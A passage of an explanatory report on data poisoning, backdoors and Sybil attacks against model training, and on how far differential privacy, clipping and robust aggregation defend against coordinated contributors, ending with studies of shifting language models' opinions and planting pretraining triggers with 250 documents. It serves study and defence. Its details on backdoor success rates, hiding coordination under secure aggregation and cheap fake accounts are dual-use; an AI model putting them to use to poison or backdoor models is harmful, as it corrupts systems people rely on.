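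The loss of accuracy on CIFAR-10 also depends on the model's starting point and on clipping. Razmi and colleagues reached 88.7% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at ε = 2 because they started from a larger network pretrained on ImageNet and privately trained only its final part. In Solanki and colleagues' experiments, a tighter clipping bound raised accuracy at ε = 1 from 44% to 57%. A company with a good pretrained model may therefore be able to stop a small group that uses a planted signal with little loss of accuracy. It would need much more noise to stop a large group, and the loss of accuracy would be harder to avoid.

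But private fine-tuning doesn't cover pretraining data. If the thousand users also post on public websites that the company collects text from, the guarantee doesn't limit what the model learns from those posts. Solanki and colleagues leave open whether collectives have the most influence through pretraining data, fine-tuning data or the preference data that companies use to adjust a finished model.

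### Who gains from a lower ε?

A company might choose a lower ε partly because it makes collective action harder. Solanki and colleagues found no specific evidence that any company has done so, but they warn that a company could use privacy as a pretext for weakening its users' influence.

They also set out a simple model of what each side wants. The company's cost is

v/ε + N(eᵋ − 1)E

where the first term is the loss from a less accurate model and the second is the expected cost of privacy harm to N people, each of whom could suffer harm of at most E. The collective's cost has the same form. Its first term is the effort of recruiting enough members to overcome the noise, and its second counts only the harm to its own members. If ε rises from 1 to 5, recruitment becomes five times cheaper in this model, but the expected harm becomes about 86 times larger. The collective may therefore prefer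 fairly strong privacy too, especially if its members would be in trouble if someone identified them. People may also be more willing to join if they believe that DP hides their part in the action.

The model illustrates the conflict but doesn't predict its outcome. Solanki and colleagues assumed that the recruitment effort is proportional to 1/ε, and they chose the constants in their example arbitrarily.

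### When members make mistakes

In these experiments, every member of the collective followed the plan exactly, but a thousand people reading instructions on a forum would make mistakes. *Sync or Sink* examines such mistakes with the same résumé task and the same type of language model, but with ordinary training, without DP.

The members were supposed to insert a certain character every 20 words and change the label of their résumé. In the experiments, up to half of them made mistakes. Some used a different character, some put the right one in arbitrary places, and some also had a random label. Each experiment ran 15 times.

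Mistakes in the labels did the most damage. For a collective that made up 0.5% of the data (100 of the 20,000 training résumés), heavy noise in both text and labels cut the success rate from nearly 100% to just under 60%. The rate fell much less when only the text was wrong. Using the wrong character also did more harm than putting the right one in the wrong place.

A small collective that followed the instructions well could outperform a larger, more careless one. A collective of 0.25% in which 10% of members made mistakes did better than one of 0.5% in which 40% did, even though it had about 45 correct résumés and the larger one had about 60. The larger collective's 40 faulty résumés contained similar signals with random labels, which taught the model something that conflicted with the plan.

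Solanki and colleagues' critical masses are therefore best-case figures for a human group. Mistakes and privacy noise would probably both raise the number of members needed, but these experiments don't measure their combined effect. A single attacker with a thousand accounts could avoid the mistakes by using a script.

### From planted signals to opinions

Steering a model on a contested opinion would likely take a larger critical mass than in these experiments, because the honest users' data in them hardly oppose the planted signal.

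Ma and colleagues' tests on wines and patients come closer to changing a model's opinion, because they altered its predictions for real, unmodified records. The attacker had to counteract the influence of honest records of similar wines and patients. But each test targeted only one wine or a small cluster of patients, and the models were linear. Changing an opinion would require changing the model's answers to many differently worded questions, which none of these experiments tested.

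The models are also small, and they choose from fixed labels or predict a single number. Even the language model in the résumé experiments only assigns labels. The datasets are small too, and at the same ε, a company with data from a million users can usually add less noise to each averaged gradient. A collective may then need a smaller share of the data than it did among 50,000 images, though that share could still mean more people.

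Another difference is who joins the collective. In experiments of this kind, the collective is usually a random sample of the records, and its size stays fixed during training. The theory of Battiloro and colleagues also assumes that members' data look like everyone else's before they change them. People who campaign for nuclear power probably differ from other users in what they ask and how they write. Battiloro and colleagues show that their guarantees still hold for such groups, but weaken as the difference grows.

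Opponents can also organise. *Sync or Sink* discusses earlier experiments in which two collectives were both much less successful when they used the same signal for different labels.

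## Experiments on federated learning

In federated learning, malicious clients control both their data and the updates they send. Since 2018, researchers have tested whether clipping and privacy noise stop such clients from planting backdoors. Their results range from almost complete protection to almost none, partly because the experiments differ in what the privacy guarantee covers and in how many attackers take part in each round.

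### Protecting records and protecting clients

*Decoding FL Defenses* (Khan, Shejwalkar and colleagues, 2025) describes two kinds of federated system. In one, the clients are a few thousand to billions of phones or similar devices, and only a tiny share takes part in each round. In the other, the clients are up to about a hundred organisations, such as banks or hospitals, and all take part in every round. A phone usually holds one person's data, so it makes sense to protect all the data on it as one unit. A hospital holds many patients' data, and Gu, Li and Xiong (2023) argue in *DP-BREM* that the unit there should be the single record.

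A record-level guarantee places almost no limit on a dishonest client. Each hospital runs DP-SGD on its own records, so its update reveals little about any one patient. But if a hospital alters 500 records, the group-privacy factor at ε = 1 is e^500. The hospital also runs the training itself, so it can skip the clipping and the noise, in which case the guarantee doesn't apply to its update.

Under a client-level guarantee, the server shortens each client's whole update to a maximum length, so even a client that invents a million records can't exceed it. The server must do this itself, or at least check it, because a dishonest client would skip it. When several clients act together, the limit on their combined influence rises with each additional client, just as it does with each additional record.

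### How secure aggregation hides coordination

Many defences against bad clients compare the updates with one another. If six of 30 clients send nearly the same update while the other 24 vary, the six stand out.

Secure aggregation masks each client's update, and the masks cancel out in the sum, so the server receives only the total. Six identical updates can have the same total as six different ones, so the total doesn't reveal whether clients are coordinating. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Your Privacy My Cloak* that this disables most published backdoor defences, because they need to inspect individual updates. Secure aggregation doesn't weaken the attack, because the masks don't change the total.

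The server can still enforce a maximum length if each client proves cryptographically that its hidden update is short enough. *Can You Really Backdoor Federated Learning?* (Sun, Kairouz and colleagues, 2019) described efficient proofs of this kind as an open problem, and later systems have made progress on it. But such a proof doesn't restrict the update's direction, so six clients who send the same update of permitted length all pass.

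### Clipping with a little noise

*How To Backdoor Federated Learning* (2018) reports an early test of a backdoor attack against client-level differential privacy. The attack still worked when the attacker controlled at least 5% of the participants in a round, or 50 out of 1,000. Tighter clipping and more noise could stop it, but they also made the model much less accurate at its ordinary task.

Sun and colleagues were more optimistic. They used handwritten digits from 3,383 people, with about 100 images each, and 30 people took part in each round. The attacker wanted the model to classify 7s as 1s, but only in certain people's handwriting. A lone attacker among 30 clients multiplies its change to the model by 30 so that averaging doesn't dilute it. This makes the update very long, so clipping shrinks it far more than it shrinks honest updates, 90% of which had a length below 2 in most rounds.

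A maximum length of 3 stopped the attack with almost no loss of accuracy. A maximum of 5 did not stop it, but adding a small amount of random noise to every parameter then weakened it further. Sun and colleagues called this "weak" differential privacy. They chose an amount of noise that worked against the attack, without aiming for a useful ε.

Even without a defence, the attack lost much of its effect once attackers made up less than 1% of all users. At 3.3%, one attacker took part in every round, and at 0.33%, one took part in every tenth round.

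In this experiment, unlike most backdoor experiments, honest users held correctly labelled examples of the images that the attacker wanted the model to misread. The attack became harder as the attacker targeted the handwriting of more people, up to 50. Sun and colleagues say this is because the model has more to learn and because honest users' examples can correct it. The second reason would apply even more strongly to a contested opinion.

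### Noise from clients and noise from the server

Naseri, Hayes and De Cristofaro (2022), in *Local and Central Differential Privacy for Robustness and Privacy in Federated Learning*, repeated this experiment with real privacy guarantees and compared two arrangements. In the first, every client runs DP-SGD on its own data, which protects individual records. In the second, the server clips the updates and adds noise to their total, which protects clients.

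Their version had 2,400 clients with 100 digits each. In each round, 24 clients took part. One of them was an attacker who had turned a single corner pixel white in the images and labelled them "0". The table gives the results after 300 rounds.

| Protection | Attack success | Accuracy on ordinary digits |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88% | 92% |
| Maximum length 5 | 37% | about 90% |
| Maximum length 3 | 7% | about 90% |
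| Maximum length 5 and weak noise | 16% | about 90% |
| Client-side privacy, ε = 7.5 | 47% | 82% |
| Client-side privacy, ε = 3 | 10% | 62% or 69% |
| Server-side privacy, ε = 8 | 38% | 83% |
| Server-side privacy, ε = 3 | 6% | 78% |

(The paper gives both accuracies for client-side privacy at ε = 3.) The two kinds of ε aren't comparable, since one covers a record and the other a client. Naseri and colleagues conclude that both arrangements defend against backdoors, and that the server-side one loses less accuracy. But clipping updates to a maximum length of 3, without adding noise, defended almost as well as server-side privacy at ε = 3 and kept accuracy about 12 points higher. Clipping seems to provide most of the protection against a lone attacker who depends on a very long update.

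Another of their tests comes closer to planting an opinion. They trained a word-prediction model on the comments of 51,548 Reddit users, with about ten users in each round, including one attacker. The attacker wanted the model to complete "people in London are" with "aggressive", and to complete two similar sentences, about the city's weather and cost of living, with other chosen words. Without protection, the three attacks succeeded 78% to 83% of the time. With server-side privacy at ε = 1.2, they still succeeded 39% to 50% of the time, while the model's accuracy at predicting words fell from about 20% to 16%. The test covered only those exact sentences, and didn't check whether the model had become more negative about Londoners in general.

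Naseri and colleagues also increased the number of attackers. They divided the digits among 100 clients, all of whom took part in every round. With ten attackers, server-side privacy at ε = 3 cut the attack's success rate from 67% to 20% and the model's accuracy from 98% to 82%. With 30 attackers, client-side privacy cut the success rate from 97% to 35% and accuracy from 96% to 70%. So the protection weakened as the number of attackers grew, but it still made the attack less successful.

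The figures for client-side privacy apply only when attackers also add the required noise. When only the honest clients added it, the backdoor worked better than with no privacy. Local protocols have the same weakness.

### More attackers in each round

The attacks in these experiments were not designed for private training, so the results may overstate the defence's strength. Qi, Wang and Huang (2024), in *Towards the Robustness of Differentially Private Federated Learning*, tested this with 100 clients, 15 of them malicious. On MNIST's handwritten digits, privacy noise cut the success of a standard backdoor from 99.8% to 14.5%, while accuracy fell only from 98.9% to 97.8%. On CIFAR-10's photographs, success fell from 96.4% to 16.8%, but accuracy fell from 68.4% to 45.1%. When they adapted an attack to private training, it succeeded at least 98% of the time on both datasets.

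However, a simple attack can succeed if enough clients take part. Li and colleagues tested attackers who follow the privacy rules. The malicious clients put a white square on half of their training images and gave those images a false label, then clipped their gradients and added noise as honest clients did. Ordinary users could do something similar by changing their data, without tampering with the software.

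The main test used MNIST with 120 clients, 30 of which took part in each round, and a record-level privacy guarantee of ε = 5. The server had no other defence. The backdoor worked on 41% of triggered images with two malicious clients per round, 82% with four, and 97% with six. Accuracy on normal images stayed at about 90% throughout.

Under the stronger privacy guarantee of ε = 1, attacks by six malicious clients still succeeded 77% of the time, while the model's accuracy fell from 89% to 79%. The same study found that privacy noise can also make coordinated clients harder to detect.

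These figures are hard to reconcile with those of Naseri and colleagues, whose client-side noise held 30 attackers in 100 to 35%. The trigger may explain part of the difference, since a white square of 8 × 8 pixels is much easier for a model to learn than a single pixel. The amount of noise may also contribute, since Naseri and colleagues' models lost more accuracy. The same ε can require different amounts of noise, depending on how much data each client has and how long it trains.

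A record-level guarantee was unlikely to stop this attack because each attacker would have altered about 250 records. This estimate assumes that MNIST's 60,000 training images were divided evenly, giving each client 500.

Li and colleagues tested a backdoor rather than a change in values, and honest clients' data do nothing to correct a backdoor. In a second test, where the model classified the sentiment of tweets, two malicious clients were enough to make the backdoor succeed 93% of the time at ε = 5. But the model classified only 65% of ordinary tweets correctly, compared with about half for guessing, so it had learned little that could interfere with the backdoor.

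The groups were also a large share of all clients. Two clients out of 30 are 6.7%, which would be about 67,000 of the chat company's million users. If the company trained on 1,000 users per round, the thousand who favour nuclear power would have about one member in each round, and that member's update would make up 0.1% of the combined update. In Sun and colleagues' experiment, attacks by less than 1% of users were already much weaker, even without differential privacy. But no experiment described here tested a group with such a small share of each round in a system of that size.

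The choice of data also affects how far the results generalise. Khan and colleagues reviewed 50 papers on federated defences and found that about 30% tested only on MNIST, which is unusually resistant to attack, and that 40% used simple attacks. Both choices make defences look more effective than they are. This casts more doubt on the MNIST results that favour privacy noise than on Li and colleagues' successful attacks on the same images.

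### Combining privacy with robust aggregation

If clipping and noise aren't enough, the server can also use robust aggregation, which combines the updates in a way that limits the influence of unusual ones. A common choice is to take the median of the updates instead of their average, but the median works badly with differential privacy. Gu and colleagues illustrate this with the numbers 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9, one of which may change by at most 1. The average then changes by at most 0.2, but the median can change by 1, so hiding the change takes five times as much noise. Using more numbers makes the average less sensitive to a single change but doesn't help the median.

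Their method, DP-BREM, which they presented at the USENIX Security conference in 2025, therefore uses an average. It protects records, and a round goes as follows:

1. Each client clips the gradient of every record and combines the result with its gradients from earlier rounds in a running average.
2. The server compares each client's running average with the global one from the previous round, and shortens the difference to a maximum length.
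3. The server averages the shortened differences, adds noise and updates the model.

The running averages help because honest clients' random fluctuations cancel out over time. A bad client that makes a small push in the same direction every round builds up a visible difference, which the server can shorten.

Adding the noise last also matters. Gu and colleagues compare limits on how slowly training converges, where B is the number of bad clients, ρ measures how much honest gradients vary, d is the number of parameters and σ is the amount of noise. If clients add the noise, the limit grows in proportion to

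(ρ + √d·σ) · √(1 + B)

If the server adds it after the shortening, the limit grows in proportion to

ρ · √(1 + B + √d·σ)

The noise multiplies the damage from bad clients in the first formula but only adds to it in the second. With ρ = 1, B = 20 and √d·σ = 10, the first formula gives about 50 and the second about 5.6, compared with 4.6 without noise.

Gu and colleagues tested DP-BREM with 100 clients on MNIST and CIFAR-10 and 400 on a set of handwritten letters and digits. Malicious clients tried to make the model inaccurate. DP-BREM was usually more accurate than the five other methods they tested, including when 30% of clients were malicious on MNIST and 15% on the other two datasets.

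Accuracy still fell as the share of bad clients grew. On CIFAR-10 at ε = 2, one of the strongest attacks reduced it from 50% with no bad clients to 44% with 10% and 26% with 20%. When a random subset of clients took part in each round, the last two figures rose to as much as 47% and 33%.

The best maximum length depends on the attack, which the server doesn't know in advance. On the letters and digits at ε = 4, with 20% bad clients, a maximum of 0.5 gave 55% accuracy under an attack that stays close to honest updates, but only 6% under one that pushes directly against them. A maximum of 2 gave 48% and 44%, respectively.

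DP-BREM took 8% to 16% more computing time per client than ordinary training. A second version, DP-BREM+, works with secure aggregation and tolerates any minority of bad clients. Clients prove that their hidden differences are short enough, and together they generate noise that none of them knows or controls. The 8% to 16% figure doesn't include this cryptography. The cryptographic work grows with the product of the number of clients, the number of bad clients and the number of parameters, so DP-BREM+ suits a group of hospitals much better than a million phones.

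Gu and colleagues measured lost accuracy but not backdoors. Their method shortens coordinated clients' updates without removing them. If 20 of 100 clients send updates of the maximum length in the same direction, they still move the average by a fifth of that length in each round.

Qi and colleagues tested their private aggregation method against a backdoor. In each round, the method divides the updates into two groups and discards the more suspicious one. With 15 malicious clients out of 100, it reduced the success rate of their adapted attack on MNIST from 99.8% to 0.4%, with an accuracy of 97.4%. On CIFAR-10, the attack's success rate fell from almost 100% to 1.6%, but accuracy was only 33%. Almost all of that loss came from the privacy noise, since a version that removed every malicious update reached only 37%. The method detects traces of that attack, so it might miss a different one.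 It also requires access to individual updates, which rules out ordinary secure aggregation.

### Privacy, robustness and accuracy together

Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues (2023), in *On the Privacy-Robustness-Utility Trilemma in Distributed Learning*, worked out how much accuracy any method must give up to have both privacy and robustness when clients don't trust the server with their data. Suppose there are n clients with m records each, and f of the clients are bad. The model has d parameters, and G measures how much honest clients' gradients differ from one another. With a record-level guarantee of ε, the error is at least on the order of

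d/(ε²nm²) + (f/n) · 1/(ε²m²) + (f/n) · G²

The formula leaves out constants and logarithmic factors. The first term is the penalty for privacy alone, and it shrinks as more clients join. The last is the penalty for robustness alone. The middle term is an extra penalty for having both, and it doesn't shrink as more clients join if the share of bad clients stays fixed.

The extra error is usually small for neural networks. The middle term divided by the first is f/d, so with 20 bad clients and a million parameters, the extra error is only 1/50,000 of the error due to privacy. Keeping it that small requires a suitable aggregation method. For the usual medians, the best known upper bound on the extra error is about d times as large. No method can guarantee a good result if at least half the clients are bad.

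Other arrangements can reduce the accuracy lost to privacy. When clients trust the server, privacy and robustness can support each other, as the work on private estimators showed. *Towards Trustworthy Federated Learning with Untrusted Participants* (Allouah, Guerraoui and Stephan, 2025) describes a method that tolerates a minority of bad clients and, when that minority is small, comes close to the accuracy possible with a trusted server without needing one. Each pair of clients shares secret random numbers, which they use to create noise that mostly cancels in the total. The server still sees individual noisy updates, so it can give less weight to those that stand out. The privacy guarantee covers whole clients. The experiments used MNIST and Fashion-MNIST.

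None of these arrangements removes the last term, (f/n) · G², because it doesn't depend on privacy. When the task is to estimate an average, the error is a squared distance, so a group of 0.1% can cause a squared error on the order of 0.001G², which is a shift of about 0.03G. This is about 30 times the shift the group could cause if each member were only a distance G from the average. The larger shift is possible because 0.1% of honest clients could be about 32G from the average without raising the overall spread above G, so the server can't distinguish a malicious group from an unusual honest one. G is likely to be large on a question that divides honest users, such as nuclear power, so a small group has more room to influence the model on that question than on one where honest users agree.

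## One attacker with many accounts

In the federated experiments, researchers fixed the number of malicious clients in advance, for example at 15 out of 100. In a service that anyone can join, an attacker can increase that number by opening more accounts.

### Why a server can't count people

Douceur's *The Sybil Attack* (2002) examined this problem in peer-to-peer networks, where computers store files or run calculations for one another. Such networks guard against bad machines by giving several machines the same task, which is useless if they are really one machine under different names.

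A server sees only messages, so a newcomer can prove that it is separate from the other participants only by doing something that one party alone could not do. The server might, for instance, ask every participant to solve a puzzle that takes an ordinary computer one minute. Douceur proved four results about tests of this kind:

- A party with ρ times the resources of the weakest honest participant can pass as ρ participants. If an old phone has to be able to solve the puzzle, a data centre can pass as thousands of phones.
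- Unless the server tests everyone at the same moment, one machine can pass the test, take a new name and pass it again, without limit.
- If the server admits anyone for whom q members vouch, then q dishonest members can vouch for any number of invented ones.
- If honest members test newcomers at different times, even a weak machine can win over separate sets of vouchers under different names. With 1,000 honest members and q = 10, it can obtain 100 identities.

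Douceur concludes that only a trusted authority can reliably tie identities to separate parties in a large system. The authority may be implicit. For example, a network that recognises machines by their internet addresses relies on the organisation that allocates the addresses. Similarly, the chat company runs its own list of accounts, but it has to rely on phone operators, banks or governments to learn whether two accounts belong to different people.

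### Accounts and persons

User-level DP limits the influence of each account. If one person controls s accounts, only the weaker bound for a group of s applies to their combined influence. At ε = 1 and a typical δ, that bound guarantees nothing once s reaches 13. Thirteen accounts among a million would hardly change the model, but the attacker can keep adding more.

OpenAI's sign-up rules tie accounts only loosely to people. According to OpenAI's *What does phone verification look like?*, new ChatGPT accounts no longer require a phone number, although a developer needs one to create a first API key, which lets software use the models. OpenAI's *How many times can I use the same phone number* says one number can verify up to three accounts. If a company with the three-account rule trained a model at ε = 1 per account, someone with one phone number could control three accounts with a combined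 ε of 3. Five numbers would be enough for thirteen accounts.

The company could instead treat all accounts with the same phone number as one unit and clip their combined gradient. The guarantee would then apply to each phone number, which corresponds more closely to a person than an account does, but not exactly.

### A script instead of a thousand members

A real group has to find people who agree with its aim and trust them with the plan. Any of them could report it to the company, and an opponent could join and submit the wrong data. Members can also make mistakes that weaken the group's effort, as in *Sync or Sink*. A single attacker doesn't have these problems, because a program can follow the plan exactly from every account.

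A single attacker can also coordinate its accounts more closely. In *The Limitations of Federated Learning in Sybil Settings* (2020), Fung, Yoon and Beschastnikh distinguish fake clients that act independently from ones that synchronise in every round of training, which volunteers could hardly do by hand. Fake clients can also stay long enough to build a reputation, or leave and return under new names so that the server can't link them to their past behaviour.

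An attacker, however, has to imitate what real members already have, such as separate devices, years of normal use and their own ways of writing. Language models have made the writing easier to imitate. The University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms* (2025) mentions a network of 1,140 accounts on X that used generative AI to hold automated conversations.

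Attackers have also run many accounts at an AI service. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes how three AI companies used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with its model Claude, or roughly 670 per account. The companies wanted to copy Claude's abilities, not to influence its training, but they used 24 times as many accounts as in the nuclear-power group.

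### Simulations with fake clients

Fung and colleagues trained a simple model on handwritten digits with ten honest clients, each holding images of only one digit. The fake clients held 1s labelled as 7s. When the server simply averaged the updates, the attack became much more successful as soon as the fakes outnumbered the honest clients who held 1s. Only one honest client held 1s, so this took two fakes.

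The attacker therefore needed a majority only among clients with data on the digit in question. If 10,000 of the chat company's million users ever raise nuclear power, an attacker might similarly need more than 10,000 accounts, or fewer if those users disagree among themselves. The analogy is rough because a chat assistant also learns about a topic from related conversations.

Tertulino, Almeida and Alencar (2026) tested larger shares of fake hospitals in *Trustworthy Blockchain-based Federated Learning for Electronic Health Records*. They divided 546,028 hospital admissions among ten simulated hospitals, which trained a small neural network to predict which patients would die in hospital. From the tenth round on, between 2 and 15 fake hospitals joined.

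In the most realistic attack, the fake accounts trained on real patient records with the outcomes reversed. The table shows the chance that the final model rated a random patient who died as higher risk than a random patient who survived. Guessing scores 0.5, and the model scored about 0.87 without an attack.

| How the server combined updates | 5 fakes (33%) | 10 fakes (50%) |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 0.74 | 0.25 |
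| Average after shortening long updates | 0.74 | 0.20 |
| Median | 0.88 | 0.19 |
| Average without the extremes | 0.88 | 0.19 |
| Krum (the update closest to its neighbours) | 0.89 | 0.11 |

The last three methods are forms of robust aggregation, and they worked well while the fakes were a minority. When fakes made up half of the participants, all three methods failed, and the model learned to rate survivors as higher risk than patients who died. The ten fakes all pushed towards the same reversed goal, while the honest hospitals had very different patients, with death rates from 0.1% to 10.5% in one simulated division.

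The second row is the most relevant to privacy because client-level DP also shortens updates. Shortening made no difference with five fake accounts, whose updates were about as long as honest ones. It helps against an attacker with one account who needs a very long update, but an attacker with many accounts can send many updates of ordinary length instead.

*Sybil-based Virtual Data Poisoning Attacks in Federated Learning* (Zhu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes an attempt to make a model classify one type of image as another, such as 1s as 7s. Twenty of the 50 real clients were malicious, and each created five fake clients, so 100 of the 150 participants were fake. The fake clients joined the attack only in the last 50 of 200 or 300 rounds. When the clients' data differed greatly, the final models made the intended mistake on 92% of the targeted digits, 80% of the targeted clothing images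 and 64% of the targeted photographs of objects. Accuracy on other images fell only modestly as the number of fake clients grew.

Neither study used DP. Clipping and noise might have weakened the attacks, but probably not enough to stop them when half or more of the participants are fake. *Mitigating Sybil Attacks on Differential Privacy based Federated Learning* (2020) describes training with user-level DP as vulnerable to fake clients and notes that existing defences have trouble detecting them when training is private.

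### Looking for contributors who are too similar

Fung and colleagues' defence, FoolsGold, doesn't require an honest majority. The server adds up each client's updates over many rounds and compares the directions of the totals. If two clients' totals point in nearly the same direction, the server gives both less weight. Adding more fake accounts makes the attack easier to detect, and the defence worked even with 990 fake accounts and ten honest clients. It did worst against a single attacker, whose updates don't resemble anyone else's.

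FoolsGold relies on fake clients resembling each other more than honest clients do. In Tertulino and colleagues' tests, this held when the fakes all sent the same update, and the model kept a score of 0.89 even when they made up 60% of the participants. But when five fakes varied their updates enough, they resembled each other less than the honest hospitals did, so FoolsGold reduced the weight of the honest hospitals instead. Within 16 rounds, the fakes' share of the total weight rose from about a third to all of it, and the model's score fell to 0.46.

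The assumption can also fail because honest people may contribute similar data. Sincere supporters of nuclear power may give nearly the same ratings, and a defence of this kind could reduce their influence even if they don't know one another. In one of Fung and colleagues' tests, FoolsGold wrongly penalised an honest client for colluding with an attacker.

Privacy measures make such comparisons harder. FoolsGold requires access to individual updates, which secure aggregation hides. In central training, the company could look for accounts that submit similar text, but only if its privacy rules allow this.

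### What a thousand accounts cost

Many services text a code to new users to check that they have a phone. Vendors with large banks of SIM cards sell access to these codes. Researchers at the University of Cambridge track the prices in the Cambridge Online Trust and Safety Index (COTSI). *Mapping the online manipulation economy* (2025), the study behind the index, covers 197 countries and more than 500 platforms. COTSI's *Methodology* lists OpenAI among the services for which vendors sell codes.

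The next table uses the average price of a code in the year to July 2025. A million fake accounts would equal the chat company's number of honest users.

| Country of the phone number | Price of one code | 1,000 accounts | 10,000 accounts | 1 million accounts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | $4.93 | $4,930 | $49,300 | $4.9 million |
| Australia | $3.24 | $3,240 | $32,400 | $3.2 million |
| United States | $0.26 | $260 | $2,600 | $260,000 |
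| United Kingdom | $0.10 | $100 | $1,000 | $100,000 |
| Russia | $0.08 | $80 | $800 | $80,000 |

At these prices, imitating the forum group would cost less than many phones. In Hardt and colleagues' résumé experiment, which did not use DP, 0.5% of the data was enough. Among a million users, that share would correspond to about 5,000 accounts, which would cost $1,300 at the US price.

Not every code works. When the Cambridge researchers tried to verify fake US Facebook accounts, they succeeded 21% of the time with one large provider and over 90% with another. If an attacker also has to pay for failed attempts, a thousand US accounts would cost about $1,240 with the first provider and $290 with the second. The table also leaves out the work an attacker must do to make the accounts behave plausibly for weeks or months. A million accounts might cost more than the table suggests, because an order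 that large could use up the cheap supply. But even at ten times the table's figure, a thousand US accounts would cost $2,600.

The company can raise the price of extra accounts by refusing phone numbers from countries where they are cheap, though this also excludes honest users there. Government rules can raise the price too. The University of Cambridge attributes the high prices in Japan and Australia to the cost of SIM cards and to photo-ID rules. After Russia banned registering accounts for other people, vendors had stopped selling verification codes for Russian numbers by September 2025, but some still operated from Russia and sold codes for other countries.

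### Limits, fees and identity checks

Limits on how much each account can contribute help against a single very active user, but an attacker can get around them by spreading the same material over more accounts. Limiting how many accounts can join from one network in a day slows the attacker down, as does excluding new accounts from training for several months. But a patient attacker can wait, and some vendors sell existing accounts.

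A fee works like Douceur's puzzles, with money as the resource. A one-off fee of $5 would raise the cost of a thousand accounts by $5,000. A fee of $20 a month would add $120,000 over half a year, because the attacker has to keep paying for all the accounts at once. But people's budgets differ even more than their computers do. A fee that a student can afford is trivial for a large company or a government, and the model would learn less from people who can't pay.

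*A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack* describes identity certification by a trusted authority as the only approach that could eliminate Sybil attacks completely. But the authority has to make sure that nobody receives two certificates, and Douceur gave no method for that. About half of the papers the survey reviewed either proposed certification or offered no solution.

Hospitals are easy to verify because governments already license them. In Tertulino and colleagues' system, an authority gives each real hospital a digital credential, and the server ignores updates from anyone without one. The server rejected all 15,785 submissions from fake hospitals, and the model's score stayed normal even when 60% of the hospitals were fake. The checks added about 1% to training time. The system records them on a blockchain so that all members can inspect them, but ordinary digital certificates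 would exclude fakes just as well if the hospitals trust a single operator. The defense depends on the authority, which could be careless or corrupt.

Checking a million people is harder. China requires identity checks for some online accounts, but DomainTools' *Account Farmers and Sellers* describes a site that advertises TikTok accounts as already identity-verified, which suggests they have passed the national check. Proof-of-personhood credentials are meant to show that each account belongs to a different person without revealing who that person is. Someone still has to make sure each person gets only one, and Douceur notes that methods for establishing people's identities online generally involve some contact in the physical world. People could also sell or rent out their credentials.

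### The price in privacy

If identity checks show the company which accounts belong to the same person, it can clip their contributions together. This strengthens the privacy guarantee, because the stated ε then holds for people instead of accounts. But the company then also has names or documents that connect people to what they submitted. DP limits what the trained model reveals about them, but it doesn't protect those records from theft, a court order or a curious employee. People who fear being identified may stop contributing, including members of collectives with good aims.

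A system could keep the two kinds of information separate by having one organisation check identities and tell the company only that an account has passed. Cryptographic proofs can show that someone is on an approved list without revealing who they are. Tertulino and colleagues released software for such proofs but did not evaluate it.

Contributors may also need protection against fake accounts that the company itself creates. In some federated systems, each device adds a small part of the privacy noise and relies on the other devices for the rest. Boenisch, Dziedzic and colleagues (2023) show that a malicious server can add fake devices to such a system and reconstruct an honest user's data, even with secure aggregation. An identity check run by the same company wouldn't prevent this.

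Identity checks also don't stop real participants who act badly. Tertulino and colleagues had the two largest of the ten genuine hospitals train on reversed outcomes. The model's average score fell to 0.41 with plain averaging. It stayed at 0.89 with the median, because the other eight hospitals were a clear majority and broadly agreed about which patients were at risk.

The chat company's users don't agree about nuclear power in that way. If the thousand people from the forum are real, they can all pass an identity check, and their ratings may look just like those of other supporters. The company would need other evidence, such as the forum thread, to show that they coordinated.

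## Experiments on the opinions and preferences of language models

A chat assistant writes answers, so coordinated data can change more than the label it gives an input. Most poisoning experiments on language models have planted triggers, but several since 2024 have shifted a model's general preferences or beliefs. Hardly any experiments of either type used differential privacy.

### Measuring a shift in values

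To find out whether a group has shifted a model's values, researchers can train two models that differ only in the group's data, then ask both the same ordinary questions without a trigger. In an opinion test, a person or another model judges which answers are more favourable to something, such as nuclear power. A refusal test counts how many requests each model refuses. In a preference test, the model chooses between two options. It often does this without writing anything, as researchers take two sentences that differ only in which brand they call better and check which one the model assigns the higher probability.

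Comparison with a clean model is necessary because every model already has leanings. In *LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025), a model with seven billion parameters chose false financial headlines 34% of the time before anyone had tampered with it. The form of the question also matters, because a model that picks the planted answer from two options may never give it when it answers freely.

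Some effects fall between a trigger and a general shift. *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (2025) describes attacks that can be triggered by a whole topic, such as any discussion of politics. A slant on nuclear power also shows only when the subject comes up, but honest users raise that subject too.

### Where contributors' data enter

Developers usually train an assistant in stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict text, most of it from the web. In fine-tuning, it learns from example conversations. In preference training, it learns from people's ratings of its answers or choices between two answers. Anyone who writes on a public website may contribute to pretraining, and users of the assistant contribute to preference training when they press a thumbs-up or thumbs-down button.

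In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) estimated how often a comment on someone else's web page would end up in pretraining data. They found comment sections on 3.4% of 181,857 pages from a public web crawl. They then inserted test comments into saved copies of such pages and processed them with the tools behind Dolma 3, an open pretraining dataset. The comments survived text extraction 72% of the time, and 5.5% of the extracted pages passed the filters for language and quality.

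Together, these figures mean that about 4% of comments would reach the training data, or about 40 if the thousand forum members each posted one comment about nuclear power. The true number could be lower, because Graf and colleagues posted nothing on live sites, which may block coordinated comments. Other developers also filter their data differently.

### Planting a trigger with 250 documents

In October 2025, Souly, Rando and colleagues from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities published *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. Its pretraining experiments on poisoning were the largest up to that time. The researchers trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters on 6 to 260 billion tokens, and mixed in 100, 250 or 500 documents in which gibberish followed a trigger phrase.

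With 250 poisoned documents in their training data, models of every size learned to produce gibberish after the trigger and wrote normally without it. The attack failed with 100 documents. The 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the largest model's training tokens and 0.0035% of the smallest model's, so success depended on the number of poisoned documents, not their share of the training data.

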